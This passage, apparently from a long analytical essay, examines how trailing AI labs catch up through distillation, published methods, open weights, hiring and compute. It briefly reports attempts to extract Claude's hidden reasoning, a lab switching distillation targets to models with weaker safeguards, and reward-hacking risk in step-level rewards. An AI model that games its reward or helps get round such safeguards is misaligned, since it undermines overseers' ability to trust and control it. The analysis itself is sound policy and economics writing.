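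Followers also have substitutes for a leader's outputs. American labs pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write worked solutions, and China has plenty of people who could do the same. A lab can also have its own model try each problem many times and train on the successful attempts. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any worked examples, but the US agencies allege that DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, partly on American models' outputs. These substitutes are slower or more expensive, so on this view, losing access to American models would raise a follower's costs without stopping its progress.

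Lambert thinks distillation is valuable to labs short of chips. Making good synthetic data takes a lot of computing, and for Olmo 3 it took millions of GPU hours. A lab that has money but too few chips can pay for a leader's API and generate the data on the leader's chips. This benefit is greatest for Chinese labs, which can't freely buy the best chips, and smaller for a rich follower such as Meta.

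Some of the case made in February is now out of date. The alleged volumes are much larger, and DeepSeek's count has risen about eightyfold. Anthropic also alleges uses beyond copying answers. It says Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement-learning environments and advance its research on model design, and that Z.ai had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests and judge its models' outputs. The rule that reinforcement learning must use a model's own outputs doesn't limit help from a judge, because the judge scores the follower's own attempts. Lambert had considered it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a judge during a live training run.

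However, Claude's help with engineering favors followers less than copying its answers does, because Anthropic's engineers can also use Claude to build environments, and they get each new version first.

The evidence is closer to Lambert's "not crucial" than to the agencies' "core." A several-fold saving matters, but it applies mostly to post-training, and the follower must still pre-train a strong model and run its own reinforcement learning. Kimi K3's uneven scores are consistent with this, since its post-training seemed closer to the frontier than its pre-training.

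### When leaders sell less

Distillation is still the clearest advantage that followers have over leaders. A leader can distill its own models, but it has no stronger outside model to learn from. American labs may well train on Chinese outputs, as the commerce ministry says, but a weaker model's outputs are of little use except in fields where that model is ahead. The benefit shrinks as the follower catches up and disappears once its own model is as good as any it can buy access to.

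A follower's gain from training on a leader's outputs grows with the gap between them only up to a point. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copying lab obtains and how much compute it has for training. The smallest Qwen model learned far less than the largest from the same teacher. A lab with a weak base model and few chips could therefore be the least able to learn from a leader, even though it has the most to learn, as in the version of the Nelson-Phelps model with a limit.

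All of this depends on leaders selling access to their best models. If a leader withholds a model, followers have to learn from an older one. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the company put a model of similar ability on general sale. If a follower then needed a month to collect data and two to train, it would match Mythos six and a half months after Anthropic first had it, though the lag counted from the general release would be only three months. While a model is withheld, only the leader can distill it into its own products.

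Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is publicly available. But a lab that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it. Lambert doubted in February that any leading lab would risk abandoning its API.

Hiding the reasoning loses the leader less business, because customers still get their answers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, and Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning. A student model that sees only the answers has to work out the reasoning for itself, which takes it back toward expensive trial and error. But the protection is incomplete. Anthropic says one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests for Claude's hidden reasoning, and although the vast majority failed, some succeeded.

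Leaders can also check who their customers are and block suspicious requests. Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity, and the US agencies recommend that companies share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The government has fewer tools. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

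These defenses are only as effective as those of the least protected leader, because a follower needs only one good model to learn from. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Each leader also loses sales by being stricter than its rivals.

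Z.ai's model also suggests that a follower can rival the best model in at least one area without using it as a teacher. At the end of September, Ruberry reported, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking. Z.ai had apparently reached that level without access to Mythos, evidently by using weaker teachers and its own training. This was about seven months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos.

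## Reusing published methods and open weights to skip stages

A follower without access to a leader's best model can still read what other labs publish and download the weights that some of them release. Both let it skip work that others have already done. Economists often call this leapfrogging, a term that covers three different savings.

A latecomer can skip an obsolete technology. Kenya, for example, expanded phone service without paying for a national copper network. In 2000 it had about one fixed telephone line per hundred people. By 2015 it had even fewer fixed lines, but about eighty mobile subscriptions per hundred people.

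A latecomer can also skip the search for the right technology. American steelmakers spent much of the 1950s adding open-hearth furnaces, even though an Austrian company had opened a commercial plant in 1952 that used a faster method, the basic oxygen furnace. By the time South Korea's state steel company opened its works at Pohang in 1973, everyone knew the oxygen furnace was better. The company bought oxygen furnaces, with Japanese help, and avoided the American mistake of investing in the older method.

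A follower can also start from someone else's half-finished product. In 1983 Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit memory chip from the American company Micron and had working chips about six months later. Samsung still had to learn how to manufacture them.

A latecomer can fail at that remaining work. In the 1970s Tanzania used World Bank money to build a modern shoe factory at Morogoro, which was supposed to supply the whole country and export to Europe. According to the economist William Easterly, it never produced more than 4% of its capacity, and it closed in 1990. Tanzania had skipped decades of developing shoemaking machinery, but it had few of the engineers, suppliers and managers that the new machinery needed.

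### Old technology

A lab founded in 2023 never had to train a model like GPT-3. This gives it no advantage over OpenAI today, because OpenAI wouldn't train GPT-3 again either. Old technology holds a leader back only if the leader keeps using it after something better is available, as Britain's railways did with their small coal wagons.

Large labs sometimes keep an old design too long. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. V3 performed as well or better after 2.8 million GPU hours of training (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), while Llama took 30.8 million on better chips.

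Most of this elevenfold difference probably comes from V3's design as a "mixture of experts," a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters, or 10.9 times as many, and the two labs trained on similar amounts of text.

Meta chose the older, dense design for Llama 3.1 because it expected training to be more stable. It knew about mixtures of experts, on which Google had published work years before. Meta switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4 less than nine months later, whereas the British wagons lasted for generations.

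Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may remain cautious and prefer proven recipes because their training runs are so large that a failure costs them many times more. But a leader with ten times a follower's compute can try the same risky method at the follower's scale for a tenth of its own budget. A leader also has to keep old models running for customers who have built products on them, but this doesn't determine how it trains the next one. A follower's advantage from skipping old technology is therefore small and probably lasts only until the leader's next big training run.

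### What rivals learned from o1

Whether followers can skip the search for a method is harder to judge, and reasoning models are the best case to study. When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that reinforcement learning had worked. It reported that accuracy rose smoothly as o1 trained for longer, and also rose as the model spent more time on each problem. It published several of o1-preview's chains of thought in full, so rivals could see what successful reasoning looked like. It did not reveal the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored attempts.

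Outsiders disagreed about the method. Some suspected that o1 explored many lines of reasoning with a search program, as chess engines explore moves. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that o1 had learned to search within its own chain of thought, without such a program. The post acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how o1 worked.

Other labs released reasoning models quickly all the same.

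| Lab | First reasoning model | Released | Weeks after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 24 |
| Mistral | Magistral | June 2025 | 39 |

Epoch AI describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which, after one lab makes a breakthrough, the others become convinced that the goal is reachable and put a lot of effort into it. The table is consistent with this effect, but it shows no tendency for labs further behind to move faster. Google and Anthropic also had to catch up with OpenAI. Release dates may also be a poor guide to who learned fastest, since Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks.

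An earlier case from biology was slower and less complete. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a contest in late 2020, and for months outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute and scored 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

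### What DeepSeek still had to find out

DeepSeek's account of R1 includes a list of failures. The team first tried reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME problems, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked only on models with 32 billion parameters or more.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Steps were hard to define and check, and the model could easily learn to raise its score without reasoning better. It then tried a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go programs. Language offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a model to choose among them reliably enough.

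Even the successful method had flaws that took more training to fix. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. The team therefore trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning, and AIME accuracy at that stage was only 59%, compared with 78% for R1-Zero. Reaching 79.8% with readable answers took another round of reinforcement learning, about 800,000 further training examples and a final round of reinforcement learning.

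The two main reinforcement learning runs took fewer than twelve of the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1, each on 512 chips. DeepSeek must have spent much of the remaining time on experiments, data and testing. Some of the work began earlier, as DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, seven months before o1.

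A hint can save a lab money even if the lab still has to search for the right method. Suppose ten methods look plausible, only one works, and each costs $5 million to try. A lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, or $27.5 million. If a leader's announcement rules out seven of them, the average falls to two attempts, or $10 million. If someone has already published the full recipe, the lab needs one attempt, or $5 million.

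This saving is an advantage of backwardness in the full sense, because it is larger for labs that are further behind. DeepSeek started from OpenAI's hints, while a lab that began work on reasoning in February 2025 also had DeepSeek's algorithm, settings and list of failed attempts.

Published recipes still need adjusting. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that its team had to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model because the theory of post-training is so undeveloped. To choose one setting for one stage, they tried four values, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU hours in total, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training.

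### The $5.6 million model

Commentators often cite DeepSeek's training costs as evidence that following is cheap. The best-known figure, $5.576 million, is for V3, the model R1 was built on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The report states that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data.

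The number is plausible for what it measures, though some people have doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported figure. The usual mistake is to compare the cost of one training run with an American lab's whole research budget.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the experiments cost, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a rough guide based on three other companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

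| Lab | Compute spending on R&D in about a year | Share spent on final training runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If DeepSeek's share fell within this range, the research behind V3 would have used $25 million to $58 million of compute in total. That is roughly four to ten times the widely cited figure, but still far below OpenAI's budget.

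### How much search remains

The same table offers a test of how much searching followers can skip. A follower that learned everything it needed from the leaders would spend nearly all its research compute on final training runs. The share Z.ai spent on final runs is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is more than twice as high, but Hailuo 02, a video model, accounted for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a low estimate, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind those models.

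Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Labs also use some of the remaining compute to generate training data and to train models they never release, rather than for search. A follower that saves money by copying may spend the savings on developing its own ideas, which would keep the ratio low even if copying had helped a lot.

The absolute amounts spent support a follower advantage more than the shares do. In a year, Z.ai spent about $190 million on research compute outside its final training runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Some of that difference probably reflects experiments that Z.ai did not have to run, but Z.ai also built weaker models and had less to spend. The figures are consistent with following being cheaper, but they don't show that followers can avoid the experiments needed to find what works. Z.ai seems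 unlikely to be avoiding most of them, since it spent seven dollars on other research for every dollar of final training.

### Starting from someone else's weights

Open weights let a lab skip pre-training, the largest single training run for most models, but don't give it the knowledge to do pre-training itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who release weights withhold the training data or the full code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. A lab that downloads weights is like a firm that imports a machine it can't build, except that the lab can retrain the model for its own purposes.

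The best-documented case is Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a setting that closely copied its own product. In Cursor's tests, Composer 2 was competitive with leading models at programming, the only thing Cursor designed it for.

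Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from Moonshot's Kimi base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. By that count, which excludes Moonshot's experiments, Cursor would have needed only a third more compute to train the whole model itself. If Moonshot spends anything like the same proportion on experiments as Z.ai, Cursor avoided much more than a quarter of the total cost with experiments included.

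Open weights also make a lab's own experiments cheaper. To see whether extra pre-training would help, Cursor first tried it on a small Qwen model from Alibaba. DeepSeek used Qwen models in the same way while developing R1.

Other cases are less certain. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* collects signs that Cursor's first Composer and SWE-1.5, a coding model from the American startup Cognition, were also built on Chinese models. One user found Composer reasoning in Chinese, and another noticed that it divided text into tokens as DeepSeek's models do. Cognition said only that it had started from a strong open-source model. A developer reportedly got SWE-1.5 to identify itself as Z.ai's GLM, but this is poor evidence because models often misidentify themselves, as when Z.ai's GLM-5 responds that it is Claude, which it often does.

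Chinese labs may also borrow from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports, based on conversations in Beijing, that many labs wait for DeepSeek's next open model because months of their own experiments can produce worse results than waiting. The author's contacts named Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as models built on DeepSeek's, but the author could not verify this.

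Moonshot can't have made Kimi K2.5 merely by retraining DeepSeek's weights. K2.5 has about 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, and Moonshot built it by training its own earlier base model, K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3. Moonshot may well have borrowed parts of DeepSeek's design, which would have saved it some of the work of finding a good design but no pre-training. Moonshot and Z.ai had also both released new models by February 2026, when DeepSeek's expected new model was still not out.

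AI Proem's contacts described expert-written training data as another half-finished product. They said a frontier lab pays about $10 million for a set of worked examples that nobody else may buy for a month or two. When the exclusive period ends, Chinese labs buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. This is off-the-record hearsay, but if it is true, the exclusive period accounts for part of the measured lag.

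### A ceiling on what weights can do

A lab with no model of its own can have one as good as Kimi K2.5 on the day it downloads the weights. A lab whose own model is slightly worse gains a little, and Moonshot, which made Kimi K2.5, gains nothing. Open weights are therefore most useful to the labs furthest behind, provided they have the chips and skill to use them.

But open weights mainly bring weaker followers closer to stronger ones, because they take a lab only as far as the best open model, and other followers make most of the top open models. By Raschka's count, the best open model is about three months behind the closed leaders, and the leaders keep improving while the lab does its own training. The lab can pass them in a specialty such as coding, as Cursor hoped to, but to pass them in general ability it needs a better base model than anyone has published, so it must do the pre-training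 it had skipped.

### What flows the other way

Leaders can also use anything a follower publishes. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to score R1-Zero's attempts, shows how quickly a published method can spread and improve. Outside researchers found that some of its adjustments bias the training, and Cursor followed them in dropping one of these adjustments, division by the group's standard deviation.

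Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, but one loses a hundredth of a point for being slightly too long. The standard deviation is then only 0.0024, so DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt a score of −3.9. A wrong answer got only −0.6 in the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts were right, so the model would learn more from a trivial difference in length than from a real mistake. Cursor's version gives the long attempt about −0.01.

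Cursor is not a frontier lab, and the leading labs reveal too little about their training for outsiders to know how much they take from DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that large labs still follow the academic literature and can easily copy from open models. They would be unlikely to ignore a free method that saved compute.

Openness can therefore favor the leader. Suppose the leader has 10 times the follower's compute and finds a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, which it keeps secret. The follower finds a method that makes training 1.3 times as efficient and publishes it. The leader can now use both methods, while the follower can use only its own, so the gap in effective compute grows from 10-fold to 15-fold. If the follower had kept its method secret, the gap would have been 11.5-fold. A follower gains on the leaders through published methods only if it learns more from them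 and from other followers than the leaders learn from it.

American product companies also build on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of launches in which prominent developers did so. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared.

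Adoption is still modest. Among American businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp, cited in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Those platforms also serve non-Chinese models. This kind of borrowing doesn't improve OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model, but it gives both companies cheaper competitors at home.

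### Closing the books

Leading labs now publish much less than they did. Google described the Transformer in full in 2017, and OpenAI gave the size and design of GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Many estimates put followers about that far behind, so a good follower may have already worked out much of a delayed paper's content by the time it appears.

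When leading labs keep their methods secret, followers have to try more methods themselves. Followers have partly made up for this by publishing their own work. For reasoning models, the most useful early recipe came from DeepSeek, and OpenAI's announcement contained very little that another lab could follow step by step.

Labs that build on open weights depend on other companies continuing to release them. Alibaba still releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that it was moving further toward closed releases. Baidu moved from closed to open with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, though Epoch AI was unsure whether it had stayed open since. Meta has moved both toward and away from open releases within two years.

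If the strongest open developers stopped releasing weights, the frontier labs would lose little, because they train their own base models. The labs furthest behind would lose the most. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, since nobody can recall published weights, but those models would quickly fall behind. At the pace of the past two years, the frontier would move 14 to 27 ECI points further ahead of them each year.

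## Hiring people who know how it is done

Even if leading labs stop publishing their methods, rivals can still hire the people who know them. Some of what these people know has never been written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," called this tacit knowledge.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design was public, but no laboratory got a laser working from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Even the builders didn't always know why their lasers worked. Some had kept an electrical lead short without realizing that its length was crucial.

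Training a large language model seems to require similar knowledge. An experienced engineer has a feel for which results from small experiments will hold in a run a hundred times larger, and for whether a sudden jump in the error rate will correct itself. A paper can list the final settings without teaching this judgment.

### Artisans, engineers and returnees

From 1718 to 1824, British law banned skilled artisans from emigrating to practice their trades. Samuel Slater broke that law in 1789 when he sailed to America. He carried no drawings, but he had spent more than six years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire cotton mill owned by a partner of Richard Arkwright, the inventor of the water-powered spinning frame. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought copies of Arkwright's machines but couldn't get them to spin properly. Slater rebuilt them with a local woodworker and a family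 of ironworkers, and had a mill running on water power by the end of 1790.

Brown already had money, toolmakers and even the machines, and one man could supply the experience he lacked. That man's knowledge was fairly old, since Arkwright had patented his frame in 1769, but cotton technology was changing slowly enough for a twenty-year-old design to start an industry.

Japan's government hired hundreds of foreign experts after 1868 and paid them extremely well. Thomas Kinder, the British director of the mint, earned more than the head of the government. But the government always meant to replace the foreigners. In 1873 it opened an engineering college under a Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer, and by 1880 Japanese engineers had dug a railway tunnel near Kyoto without foreign supervision. The head of the railways, Inoue Masaru, had studied in London in the 1860s, so he could judge the foreigners'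 advice.

In 1976 a Taiwanese government institute licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and sent several dozen engineers to RCA to learn it. The technology was well behind the best, but Taiwan now had people who had run a chip plant. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, drew on them when he founded the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. By around 2000, according to the scholar AnnaLee Saxenian, engineers who had studied in the United States had started about two-fifths of the companies in Taiwan's main science park. Many still worked with former colleagues in California, so they kept learning after they moved home. Even so, TSMC took about three decades to pass Intel in manufacturing.

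### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The most detailed data on a follower lab's staff concern DeepSeek. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and 80, or about 30%, had some American affiliation. At least 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had also spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The first version of the study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, had put the share with an American affiliation at 24% a year earlier, and most of that group had spent only one year in the United States.

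More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had no recorded foreign experience, which suggests China's absorptive capacity more than borrowed know-how. The 80 researchers with American ties were the most cited group, but an affiliation with an American university doesn't mean someone knows how OpenAI trains its models.

The Hoover Institution also found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and it concludes that America has a problem keeping the researchers it trains. That figure alone can't support the conclusion. Chinese researchers who stay in America rarely sign DeepSeek's papers, so a study of those papers will mostly miss them.

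The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used a better sample for this purpose, 675 leading researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of the 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there six years later. Both results can be true, because a lab the size of DeepSeek needs only a few dozen returnees.

Fewer people now go abroad in the first place. Nearly 70% of researchers with a first degree from China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. These figures imply a fall of about 45% before that year, so about half of the total drop came in the last year. A larger supply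 of researchers at home will help Chinese labs, but this is not an advantage of backwardness, because it would help them just as much if nobody were ahead of them.

Researchers who move directly from a leading lab to a Chinese one are the closest parallel to Slater, but the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the example of Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. In the same article, a doctoral student in Texas guesses that 30% of the AI researchers around him go back to China.

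### Who pays more

Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It puts the difference at about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. That looks too high, since the unadjusted ratio is only a little over two and lower Chinese prices should shrink it. Still, the leaders pay more, and probably by a wider margin for famous researchers.

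Leaders also attract people from one another and from smaller rivals. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff turnover, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was going to Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Thinking Machines, a well-funded American startup, has lost four co-founders in a year. The latest to leave, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

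Broader data show the same pattern as the moves of famous people, which are a poor sample of all moves. An analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, obtained by Fortune (2026), shows OpenAI and Anthropic gaining in the market for AI engineers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta stumble.

### Meta buys a team

Meta made the most expensive attempt to reverse this flow. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Press reports that summer described more than fifty hires, many from OpenAI and Google, and a few offers above $100 million.

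Meta had plenty of chips and had trained large models for years, but its Llama 4 had been a disappointment that April. According to Fortune (2026), Meta had also been accused of manipulating test results, and one of its executives denied that the company had trained on test questions.

The unit's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Kahn (2026) wrote that, by Meta's own results, it was competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not ahead on every task. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that by September a later version, still in limited preview, was third behind two Claude models.

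Meta released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. Lambert judged that they were behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder one, in which private questions or answers account for 60% of the score. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places. Opus 5.5 came first with 58, and Google's best model came sixth with 50. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, which covers work with PDF documents, but apparently scored no more than 50 overall. Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

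| Date | Meta's model | Version of the index | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 4 | 52 | Fourth |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 4 | 62 | Third |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 5 | 44 | 14 points below October's leader |

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so the drop from 62 to 44 doesn't mean Meta's models got worse. But Meta ranks lower on the new index, and the leaders have since improved. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model at 65, 21 points above Muse Wonder.

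Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) argues that the new models do unusually well on unfamiliar tasks. Its evidence compares Muse Wonder Full with Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3, so both could still trail Anthropic's models on unseen questions.

Meta's experience suggests that a rich follower can become competitive again in about a year by hiring experienced people, but Meta has not caught up with the leaders. Moonshot had no comparable hiring budget, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the same index, two points above Meta's Muse Wonder.

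It is hard to say how much of Meta's recovery came from the new people. Meta had chips before it hired them and Llama 4 still went badly, which suggests that know-how or management was the problem. But the company also rebuilt its whole training system after the reorganization and trained Muse Wonder in a new gigawatt-scale data center. We can't observe how Meta would have done with the new computers but without the new researchers.

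Some of those researchers have already left Meta. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch, who joined from Thinking Machines in the autumn of 2025, had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse. Meanwhile, Meta kept recruiting. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported in August that Metz had joined after a stint at Thinking Machines and a second one at OpenAI. He presumably brought some newer knowledge of OpenAI, though outsiders can't tell how much.

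### Rules that slow people down

Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time, restrict the flow of tacit knowledge in the United States. They matter much less among the leading labs because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based in California, which has refused to enforce most of them since the nineteenth century. Britain allows them if they are reasonable, and China allows them for up to two years. Jumper, who worked for Google DeepMind in London, reportedly has to spend a year on paid "garden leave" before he starts at Anthropic.

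Immigration rules mostly hurt employers in the leading country. In September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers. A lab that pays a junior researcher $350,000 a year can afford the fee, but a small startup may not be able to.

China has restricted some AI researchers' travel abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Outsiders don't know how many people these restrictions cover. Britain tried to keep its artisans at home because it was ahead, whereas China is a follower trying to stop richer employers from hiring its staff. The policy may keep good people in Chinese labs, but it also cuts them off from the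 conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads.

Trade-secret law works best against people who copy files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. xAI sued one of its former engineers in 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. An engineer who leaves with only experience is much harder to sue, because courts generally let people use their own skills in a new job.

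### How quickly a recipe ages

Slater's knowledge stayed useful for decades, but an AI researcher's can be out of date within months. An engineer might leave a leading lab knowing exactly how to build its current best model. If her new employer needs six months to build the equivalent, and the frontier rises 20 ECI points a year, the employer will be 10 points behind when it finishes.

This is a large improvement for a lab that had been trailing by 30 points, but a lab that had been trailing by 8 gains nothing from the recipe, because it would have done better with its own work. If the engineer first has to take a year of garden leave, the finished model is 30 points behind, and even the lab that had been trailing by 30 gains nothing.

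Hiring is thus an advantage of backwardness in principle, since the recipe is worth more to a lab that is further behind. But such a lab usually has less money, fewer chips and less to offer an ambitious researcher. Meta could afford to hire from the leading labs because of its advertising business, and very few followers have a similar source of income.

General research skill stays useful longer than any particular training recipe. Someone who has learned to choose good experiments will still be good at it next year, which is probably why labs pay so much for researchers whose specific secrets will soon be out of date. But this skill is equally useful to a leader. As Epoch AI points out, researchers move both to and from labs with more compute, and knowledge that spreads by proximity probably favors the cluster of rich labs around San Francisco.

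The net effect of hiring is uncertain because nobody has published a full count of moves between leaders and followers. Judging by the pay and turnover data, hiring probably helps leaders at least as much as it helps followers as a group, although it has helped Meta. Hiring favors followers less than distillation does, because leaders can also recruit good people from the labs behind them.

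## Buying compute

A follower that can't hire a leader's engineers can still try to buy the machines they use. Nineteenth-century latecomers bought theirs from British machine makers, though Britain tried to stop them. From 1774 Parliament banned exports of tools and machines for making cloth, but smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. In 1799 William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building spinning machines in Verviers, now in Belgium, and his family's works later supplied mills across the continent. In 1825 the government began licensing some machine exports. Parliament repealed the rest of the ban in 1843, partly because British machine makers complained that the ban sent their customers to foreign rivals.

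After that, latecomers could order the same equipment as the leader. When the Osaka Cotton Spinning Company opened in 1883, it ran on machines from Platt Brothers of Oldham, which also equipped the mills of Lancashire.

AI chips are similar in some ways. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, sells to both leaders and followers, and its customers can use engineering they couldn't reproduce. But quantity matters much more in AI. A small mill with good machines could spin yarn as fine as a large mill's, but a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips can't simply make a tenth as many frontier models, because each model's quality depends on how much computation goes into it.

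### How much of the frontier is compute

The most detailed attempt to separate compute from know-how comes from three MIT researchers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated its training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

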